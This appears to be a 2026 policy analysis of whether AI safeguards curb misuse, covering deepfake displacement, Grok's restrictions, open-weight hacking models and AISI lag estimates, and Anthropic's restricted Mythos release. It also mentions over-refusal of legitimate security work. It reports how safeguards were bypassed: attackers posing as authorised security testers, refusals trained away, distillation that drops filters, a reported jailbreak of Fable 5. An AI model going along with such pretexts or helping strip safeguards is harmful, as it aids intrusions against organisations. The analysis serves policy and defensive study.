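MrDeepFakes shut down on 5 May 2025 after a service provider cut it off. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined whether activity on three other forums changed after these events.

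They used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the closure and the new law. For each forum, the estimate was a weighted average of several other pornographic sections, an average that had closely followed the deepfake section before the closure. In the 23 weeks after the closure, the deepfake section of one forum received about 737 more posts a week than estimated, and the 4chan board received about 3,294 more. A third forum also saw growth in AI-generated images, though not in posts that users had labelled as fakes.

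Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that pressure on one site mostly moved the activity to others. Their results are better evidence that the activity continued than that it moved. MrDeepFakes received about 49,000 posts in seven years, or roughly 134 a week. Even if it was much busier towards the end, its users could hardly account for thousands of extra posts a week elsewhere. On the first forum, the growth began in March, before either event. Image generators were also improving quickly in 2025, which would have increased deepfakes much more than the ordinary pornography used for comparison.

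When the model-sharing site Civitai banned content showing real people, users reportedly transferred about 5,000 deepfake models to another platform, Hugging Face, according to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). Cui and colleagues found that 4chan's users got almost all their explicit models from a single archive. The original hosts had deleted 63% of the archive's models at least once, but people could still download them.

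### How much the safeguard explains

In January 2026, a service with a mass audience went from almost no safeguard to a partial one within two weeks. This was close to a natural experiment, but other things changed at the same time. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews. The subscription requirement came one day before that deadline. Victims were protesting in public, and X threatened to report to the police people who looked for child abuse material. Some users may have stopped because they feared prosecution or because the craze had passed.

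Comparing Grok's public account with the private chatbot removes much of this uncertainty. In mid-January both had the same owner and faced the same bad press and regulatory scrutiny. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reported that the public account was no longer producing a flood of sexualised images, but that the chatbot complied with most of the Reuters reporters' requests. Publicity alone can't explain that difference, so the restrictions on X were probably the main reason the public account produced fewer of these images.

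This comparison doesn't show how many people gave up and how many switched to the app. X could answer that by publishing the number of images made through each route before and after each restriction. But it refused Fontana and colleagues' request for data under EU law and, according to Marsh, blocked another group's research.

Even so, the case weakens the claim that safeguards have no effect on people who misuse AI. Many of the people who made the January images were probably opportunists, who used Grok because it was free and easy to reach and others were using it. Criminologists have found that modest obstacles stop many opportunistic offenders. Stopping them also prevents a larger share of the harm from deepfakes than it would from biological weapons, where a handful of people could do most of the damage. Each deepfake hurts a particular person, so a large drop in the number of deepfakes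 probably spares many victims.

The claim still holds for people determined to make an image of a particular person. About 56% of the 4chan items showed people who weren't celebrities, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that requesters there often described their targets as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. A restriction on X offers little protection against these offenders, because they can get the same picture free from a volunteer.

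### Pressure from outside the company

The case supports the other half of the objection, that voluntary rules don't bind a reckless developer. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The EU's Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks of its service, but none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. X restricted the tool only after a public outcry and the first contact from regulators.

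Regulators have moved slowly. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January and decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that British law limits what Ofcom can do about standalone chatbots, including the standalone Grok, which kept making the images. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, narrows the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but it had not yet reached even a provisional finding.

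India, Malaysia and the United States also began investigations in January, but Grok kept operating in the US with limited government intervention, according to Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in January over explicit deepfakes of herself. The European Commission opened an investigation of X in early 2026 and had announced no outcome by 3 December. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect that week. Because the ban covers the tools themselves, it may reach the private version of Grok, which Ofcom could not reach.

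## Models that anyone can download: GLM-5.2, DeepSeek and Kimi

The most committed makers of sexual deepfakes ran open-weight image models on their own computers, so restrictions on Grok didn't affect them. Hackers can do the same with language models, and in 2026 downloadable models came closer to the best hosted ones. The three most relevant here were made by Chinese companies: GLM-5.2 from Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), V4-Pro from DeepSeek, and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI.

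### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

The US government could restrict Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because people could use it only through services that Anthropic or its partners controlled. No government could do that to GLM-5.2, because Zhipu can't withdraw or patch downloaded copies, or monitor or ban the people using them. AISI's July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

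Investigators also lose the evidence that users of a hosted model leave behind. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide that Zhipu wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, points out that the developer of an open-weight model can't trace misuse back to its source.

Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can retrain it to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 AISI finding that this can take just minutes. Gomes adds that some hosted models have the same weakness because their developers let customers train them further. However, those developers can check what customers are doing or end the service.

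Most people who want a model without refusals can download one instead of altering one themselves. Alger (2026) reports that the security company ThreatDown found 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored", and that people downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. The download count doesn't measure how many people intend harm, because one person can download a model many times, and many users probably want these models for fiction, role play or security work that other models wrongly refuse.

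### How AISI measured the capability lag

AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier hosted models on two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and cryptography. Eighteen of the tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight would normally need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

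The other kind was a simulated network. AISI gives the most detail about The Last Ones, in which a model starts inside a company network of about 20 computers and tries to complete a chain of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts.

To get the lag, AISI looked for an earlier hosted model that performed about as well and counted the months between the two releases.

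| Open-weight model | Closest hosted model on the short tasks | Lag | Closest hosted model on The Last Ones | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI concluded that the lag was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. That range understates V4-Pro's lag, because V4-Pro did worse on the network than a hosted model released seven months earlier, which wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it came out.

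Safeguards barely got in AISI's way. V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, and the testers simply tried again a few times until it complied.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28. These prices are for the developers' own services, so they don't show what an attacker would pay to run a model privately.

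For an ordinary criminal, the lag may already be over. The hacker in Addis Ababa used Opus 4.5 and one other model to break into 14 companies. By June 2026, anyone could download a model that got about as far as Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated network.

The networks were easier targets than many real companies because they had no defenders and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also couldn't tell whether a model that got stuck lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had failed to keep track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

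A more important limitation is that the comparison relies on hosted models released by February. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The study's results can't be used to predict how long open-weight models will take to catch up with those two, and how defenders use that time depends on its length.

### Kimi K3 and the months that followed

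Kimi K3 came closer than GLM-5.2 to the best American models. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in July, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole chain in one of ten attempts, while the best hosted models did so in six or seven.

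Kimi K3 was much weaker at the most dangerous part of the assessment. On 41 tasks that involved turning known V8 flaws into working attacks, it never got far enough to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best hosted models did so on about 20. Kimi K3's overall score was 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full capabilities, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. For an attacker who can't get past those safeguards, Kimi K3 may already be a better tool than the American models.

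By October, Zhipu's newer GLM 5.3 could build working attacks on a different browser, Firefox. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes in *Open-weight models* how the model used Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. It turned them into one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 per attack. This was easier than discovering new flaws because the fixes showed the model where to look, but attackers can read published fixes too.

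Estimates of how far open models lag in general ability vary with the tests. Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, compared with its earlier estimate of three. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may have trained their models on public questions, knowingly or not, which would make the models look more capable than they are. This is less of a problem for AISI's estimate, because AISI uses its own short tasks.

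The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If hosted models suddenly improve, an open-weight model four months behind may be much less capable by comparison than one with the same lag was a year ago.

### A model that refused nothing

The nonprofit SaferAI tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse dangerous work. The model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test with it.

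Some of the tasks were dual use, so a model that rejected all of them would also refuse many legitimate users. Still, GLM-5.2 seems to have had almost no safeguards for an attacker to remove.

The biology result matters more, because FAR.AI's random search found no universal biology jailbreak in any of the four hosted services it tested, and someone who downloads GLM-5.2 apparently doesn't need one. SaferAI judged the model to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and hacking. AISI's more detailed study covers only hacking, so how far the model lags on biology is less certain. Even so, it now looks as if an attacker can avoid the hosted services' strong biology protections by waiting for a comparable model to download.

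### Which models attackers use

Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike could see which AI models four hacking groups used because the groups had left the servers running their AI tools open to the internet. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), a summary of a WIRED article, reports that the models were mostly versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek's open-weight models. The attacks took place between May and August 2026. One group, which worked in Spanish and English, compromised at least 15 organisations while targeting healthcare in Argentina.

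CrowdStrike's findings are better evidence of attackers' preferences than Cisco Talos's chat logs, which came from programs that mostly run hosted models. CrowdStrike looked at the attackers' own servers, where open-weight models would also have left traces. But the findings cover only four careless groups, and more careful ones may choose differently.

Other reports describe attackers using open-weight models but don't show how often this happens. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek's models against organisations in Asia. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* describes an operation that combined DeepSeek with another company's commercial model.

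People can use open-weight models through a hosting service instead of running them privately. DeepSeek offers its models through its own service, and other companies host them too. VPNCentral's *Threat Actors Use AI Tools for 30-Minute Domain Compromise in 2025* mentions LAMEHUG, malware that sent requests to Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5 through Hugging Face. A hosting company can log such requests and cut off the sender, as Anthropic can with Claude.

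Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that attacks using Chinese AI are harder to trace and stop because the companies behind it don't report criminal use of their products. If so, foreign investigators may find an attacker who uses DeepSeek's own service almost as hard to trace as one who runs a private copy, although DeepSeek itself could still see the requests.

### Did banned groups switch to their own models?

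Some analysts say sophisticated attackers have moved to models they control. SecDev's *The New Attack Surface* refers to "growing evidence" that advanced criminal and state-backed groups either jailbreak commercial models or run open ones locally. A stronger claim is that bans drove state-backed groups to run their own models. To confirm it, researchers would have to find a group that used a hosted model, lost its account, and then started running its own. None of the cases here shows all three steps.

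According to Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI, including DeepSeek and other open models. TeamT5 couldn't always tell which model a group had used. It said DeepSeek was popular with Chinese hackers because it performs well and they can customise it, and its chief analyst also mentioned the model's very weak safeguards against hacking. A hacker could choose DeepSeek for any of these reasons without ever having had a Claude account, especially in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve.

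A July attack on Taiwan's government is even less conclusive. According to Lee, the attackers ran up to eight AI agents over four days, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli firm Dream, which studied the attack, couldn't determine which model the attackers had used. The attackers had told the model that the work was an authorised security test, which suggests that it still refused some requests and so wasn't a copy with its refusals removed.

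Cisco Talos saw one person switch to an uncensored version after a censored model refused a request, and the uncensored version did the work. This is direct evidence that a refusal can lead someone to use another model, but it is a single case, and nothing suggests that the person worked for a state.

Mali's Lakana 360 is an example of an intelligence service running models on its own computers. But the consultant had already built the system that way when Anthropic banned the account, so the ban can't have caused that choice.

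Where Anthropic could see what banned users did next, most tried to return to Claude with new accounts. Anthropic says the criminals who tried to reach an unreleased Claude model attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. They evidently thought the best hosted model was worth far more effort than a free download.

These observations are biased because Anthropic can't track people who leave and don't come back. A group that moved to a private model and ran it carefully would leave very little evidence. The claim about state-backed groups is therefore plausible but unproven.

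Weak safeguards on ordinary hosted models may also be part of the reason few attackers have switched to downloadable ones so far. CrowdStrike's four groups often got past the safeguards by claiming to be doing authorised security tests, much as the hacker in Addis Ababa had done. While that keeps working, an attacker can stay with the more capable hosted model and replace an account when necessary. More attackers would probably switch if hosted services became harder to fool.

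### Hardware, skill and quality

Running the largest models takes expensive equipment. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because using these models takes computing power and expertise.

Attackers can reduce that obstacle by using someone else's hardware. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* lists several ways, including paying for services that accept bitcoin and using private AI servers left open to the internet. A paid host can monitor its customers, but the owner of an unprotected server may not know that anyone else is using it. Gomes notes that smaller or compressed models can run on ordinary computers, though they are somewhat less capable.

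Skill makes a larger difference. Cisco Talos found that beginners could get AI to build working malicious tools, but the tools did little and the beginners struggled to improve them, while experienced attackers built highly effective ones. In June, Lawfare reported that open-weight models were already speeding up experts' work, but that nobody could simply ask one to carry out a fully automated campaign. Kimi K3's one complete run through AISI's network a month later suggests that this will soon be possible, at least against poorly defended targets.

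Beginners can buy ready-made criminal AI, but much of it isn't what the sellers claim. ThreatDown (2026) sorted most of the products it found into three kinds: jailbroken access to a mainstream model, resold access to a legitimate service, and scams that deliver nothing. It found very few models that criminals had trained themselves. Many buyers who think they have left the mainstream companies' services are therefore still using them, and those companies may be able to detect these buyers.

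People also stay on hosted models for their quality. ReliaQuest, which monitors criminal forums, reports that leading hosted models still appeal to attackers who want better results or in-depth research, so jailbreaks for these models continue to circulate. Hosted models will keep this advantage only while downloadable models lag behind them.

### Copying a model without its safeguards

Rival developers can shorten the lag through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. This is often legitimate, as when a company uses its own large model to train a smaller one. Anthropic objects to companies that secretly distil its models without permission, and says it has disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February 2026.

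The copy gains abilities from the original but not the safeguards around it. Filters, monitoring and account checks are separate from the original model, so training on its answers doesn't reproduce them. The answers do include refusals, but whoever assembles the training data can leave them out. Anthropic found in its own experiments that copying a leading model's general reasoning can help a weaker one develop dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, even if the copied answers contain little about either subject.

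For five of the companies, Anthropic published how many exchanges with Claude it had observed:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

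The companies can't be ranked by their totals because the periods differ too much. The totals also come from Anthropic's own investigation of its competitors, in which Anthropic attributed the campaigns to them with high confidence.

Anthropic accuses Moonshot of more than distillation. It says that Moonshot secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, according to Anthropic, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. If the requests were spread evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, so none would necessarily have looked unusual. The accusation, if right, complicates tests of Kimi through Moonshot's own service, because some answers might come from Claude.

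Bans did little to stop the largest campaign. Alibaba was using two groups of accounts, and when Anthropic banned the nearly 5,000 accounts in the first, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

Stronger safeguards stopped Zhipu from copying one model. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers to hacking problems, but gave up because the model's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. This is unusually clear evidence of displacement, since Anthropic describes both the move and the reason for it. As with the attackers in Anthropic's hacking cases, the weaker hosted models were the easiest alternative.

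Nobody has shown how many months distillation cuts from the lag. Chinese developers also do a great deal of their own research, and GLM 5.3 might have been nearly as good at hacking without any copied answers. But if distillation helps as much as Anthropic believes, safeguards on hosted models can also delay comparable downloadable models that lack safeguards, a benefit that refusal tests don't measure.

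### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data is probably the most promising safeguard for an open-weight model. Restoring that knowledge is harder than removing refusals because it takes suitable material and further training.

Hacking may be an especially hard subject to filter. A model with general programming skill can often find ways to break software, and a developer can't remove that skill without ruining the product. Anthropic's finding that dangerous abilities can come from general reasoning supports this. Filtering may work better for biology, because making a particular pathogen depends more on specific facts and procedures.

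### Whether to restrict open weights

By August 2026 the United States was considering a ban on open-weight AI, according to *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026). The Next Web reported that a voluntary White House scheme for checking new models' hacking abilities covered certain closed models but apparently not open ones. The scheme therefore seems to have left out the models that developers can't withdraw after release.

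The main argument for restriction is that nobody can reverse a release. If a hosted model turns out more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can add safeguards the next day. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues that companies "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because attackers adapt faster than the people they attack. He says a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

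Gomes replies that restrictions may push people towards tools that nobody oversees. If governments limit open models without offering an alternative, users may turn to informal copies, foreign providers and smuggled hardware. As evidence, Gomes cites a network that evaded American export controls by smuggling at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors in 2024 and 2025. In a 2025 survey, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that their employees were using prohibited AI tools.

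This evidence shows that some people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions make things worse overall. The smuggling figure doesn't show how many more chips would have reached China without the controls. An office worker who uses a forbidden chatbot to write a report poses a different problem from a hacker with a private model. Gomes is more convincing about the harm to countries that can't afford to train their own models and would become more dependent on a few foreign companies.

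Open-weight models have safety benefits too. AISI uses them for some of its own research, and Tse and colleagues point out that outsiders can examine them for flaws and run them without sending private data to another company. Wei (2026) argues in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* that closed models aren't inherently safer. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself in July, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos considers Delangue's claim overstated.

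Gomes would keep models open and put the controls in the hardware, using chips that can prove what kind of work they are doing and an international body to oversee them. Such a system might eventually restrict how private copies are used, which no developer can do. But people would keep using older chips without these controls for years, and attackers would have good reason to choose them.

The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ban would stop American companies from publishing weights but leave GLM-5.2, V4-Pro and Kimi K3 with everyone who has downloaded them. Deleting the public copies wouldn't solve this either. Users of 4chan's deepfake board could still get models that the original hosts had deleted, because someone had kept an archive.

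Restrictions could do more about future models if Chinese developers or their government take part. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter limits for open-weight releases than for hosted ones, since a developer can't correct a mistake once the weights are public. Zhipu helped write that advice, but only after it had released GLM-5.2 without publishing a safety framework for it. If Zhipu holds back its next model until the model meets the stricter limits, attackers may have to wait longer than AISI's four to seven months.

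## Claude Mythos Preview: holding back a capable model

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can decide who uses it. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had turned out to be exceptionally good at hacking. The company gave it only to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

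### Who got access and on what terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own products and in open-source software.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The company also donated $4 million to open-source organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

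Anthropic held the model back because Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, nearly all without human guidance. Some were in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level soon and said it still needed better safeguards before it could offer such a model to everyone.

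Anthropic didn't mention its safety framework in the announcement, so the decision shows that the company was willing to hold back the model, but not that its written rules required it to.

The terms changed several times during the year:

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces access for about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
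| 9 June | A few partners get Mythos 5; the public gets Fable 5, the same underlying model with strong safeguards |
| 12 June | The US government restricts both new models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens a wider trusted access programme with three tiers, and moves the Glasswing members into it |

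For the first nine weeks, the public couldn't use a model of this class at all. From June, people could use Fable 5 for most purposes, and Anthropic reserved access with fewer safeguards against hacking for vetted organisations.

By December the gap between the restricted and public models had narrowed further. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest restricted version costs about a third of what Mythos Preview did. On one of the company's hacking tests, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, while Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards switched off. The public can use Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on, so those safeguards now provide much of the protection that Anthropic's list of approved organisations provided in April.

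### The American export order

According to an article on the website of Rep. Liccardo's office, US officials considered export controls before June, after Anthropic gave a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos. Anthropic withdrew the company's access, and the government held off on the controls.

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from accessing either model. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone.

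Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit code.

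If those tests are right, the order kept very little from attackers, because they could download a model that did the same thing. In the cost model, that alternative was already free. The order had some effect on the developer, since Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company said that if the government applied that standard to everyone, developers could release almost nothing. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It also said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern,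 so outsiders have had to judge the dispute mostly from the company's account.

Approved defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, and foreign partners for longer. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg that the suspension gave companies less time to prepare before attackers learned to make full use of such models (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*). The order didn't cover older Claude models, so any partners who still had Mythos Preview could presumably have kept using it.

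### An uninvited group on the first day

Anthropic's restriction appears to have failed on the day it began. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement and had been using it regularly since.

The account came from one unnamed person, who supported it with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The person said the group hadn't used the model for hacking or other security work. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor and had no sign that the activity had gone further or affected its own systems. Fortune (2026) and other outlets relied on Bloomberg for the story, so their reports don't independently confirm it.

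Nobody has reported any damage from this access, but that seems to have depended on the group's intentions, since the restriction didn't stop them from using the model for two weeks. A spy or an extortionist with the same access would have had little reason to reveal it to a journalist.

A much more determined criminal failed to get an unreleased Claude model. This was the Russian-speaking attacker mentioned earlier, who went after about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Anthropic says the attacker tried more than a dozen routes to the model and all of them failed. The attacker had already stolen about 26 gigabytes of data from an earlier victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

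Anthropic is describing the strength of its own defences here, and it hasn't said which model the attacker was after. But the company admitted in the same report that the attacker had stolen working keys for its public models from other companies. Those keys evidently didn't give access to the unreleased model. Keeping a model off the ordinary service therefore removed the easiest route attackers had used to reach Claude, which was to steal or buy a customer's access.

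The restriction may also have protected the model from copying. Anthropic detected large distillation campaigns by seven Chinese developers against its public models, but no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. It could have missed some, though millions of requests would be easier to notice from a few hundred approved organisations than from the public.

Every organisation that gets access brings employees and suppliers whom the developer has to trust. Anthropic required the roughly 150 organisations it added in June to meet its security standards before getting access. But expanding from about 50 organisations to about 200 still gives intruders more targets, and a developer can't help many defenders without taking that risk.

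### How long attackers had to wait

Other developers had comparable models within months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview. Commentators disagreed about how close the two were, partly because Anthropic had two versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI explains that an early internal version was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the version Glasswing partners received was much better at turning flaws into working attacks.

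AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, gives a rough comparison:

| Model | Available from (2026) | Who could use it | Complete attacks on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Selected organisations | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | The public, with safeguards | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July | Anyone, by download | 1 of 10 |

AISI also had a harder network, called Cooling Tower, that no model had completed before. Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts.

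By July, four publicly released hosted models had completed The Last Ones, according to UK AISI and CAISI. The public versions of the American models have safeguards. OpenAI also limited the release of its next models, the GPT-5.6 series, in late June. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, says the company reportedly agreed with the US government to a controlled release until CAISI had tested the models. In September, OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

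The restriction on Mythos Preview did little to delay an attacker who could beat those safeguards. In May, AISI's team had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. However, getting some tips is much easier than running a long attack through an account that OpenAI monitors.

Attackers who wanted a model with no such controls had to wait longer. Based on AISI's measured lag of four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview, released on 7 April, would have been expected between early August and early November. AISI had warned that the estimate might not hold for a jump this large, but it was about right.

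Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model could complete AISI's hardest network.

Mythos 5 came out in June, and a downloadable equivalent appeared about five months later. AISI hasn't published a comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos Preview on these networks. But Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so Kimi K3.1 Pro has probably caught up with both, about seven months after Mythos Preview's launch. Kimi K3, which anyone could download from late July, was still well behind.

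Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. One such model was available to download five months later, slightly sooner than Anthropic had expected, though its prediction was about many companies.

Moonshot did apply one control that remains in place after the model is downloaded. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to attack computer systems. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) explains that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so general progress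 raised the score by several times more than the filtering lowered it. The weakened model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, which supports the earlier point that hacking ability is hard to filter out of a capable programming model.

### Thousands of flaws and a few hundred fixes

The restriction gave approved defenders a head start of between a few weeks and about seven months, depending on what else attackers could use. By early June, the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that Anthropic classed as high or critical severity.

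The maintainers of open-source projects repaired flaws much more slowly than Anthropic's scans found them. Aspen Digital summarises an update that Anthropic published on 22 May about its scans of more than 1,000 projects. The scans had found 23,019 possible flaws, of which Anthropic had so far confirmed 1,587 as real and serious. It had reported an estimated 530 of these to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't design the repairs fast enough.

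The backlog grew over the following months. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found. In a critical review in November, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of the reported flaws had been fixed, compared with 14% of those reported by May.

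The two counts may not cover the same kinds of flaw. If they do, maintainers fixed roughly 25 flaws a month between May and November, and at that rate fixing the rest would take about 16 years.

The ledger probably leaves out much successful work. Botcrawl, a security news site, reports that Mozilla credited early work with Mythos for 271 fixes in one version of Firefox, which is more than the total number marked as fixed in the ledger. Companies can also repair their own products without telling anyone. Project Glasswing may therefore have achieved much more at well-staffed companies than among volunteers, who maintain a lot of the software those companies use.

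Even a published fix protects only people who install it. Zhipu's GLM 5.3 turned public Firefox fixes into working attacks before the corrected versions had reached users. Aspen Digital cites figures showing that attackers now start exploiting a flaw, on average, less than a day after it is disclosed. Meanwhile, the median time organisations take to fully resolve flaws that the US government lists as under attack has risen from 32 days to 43.

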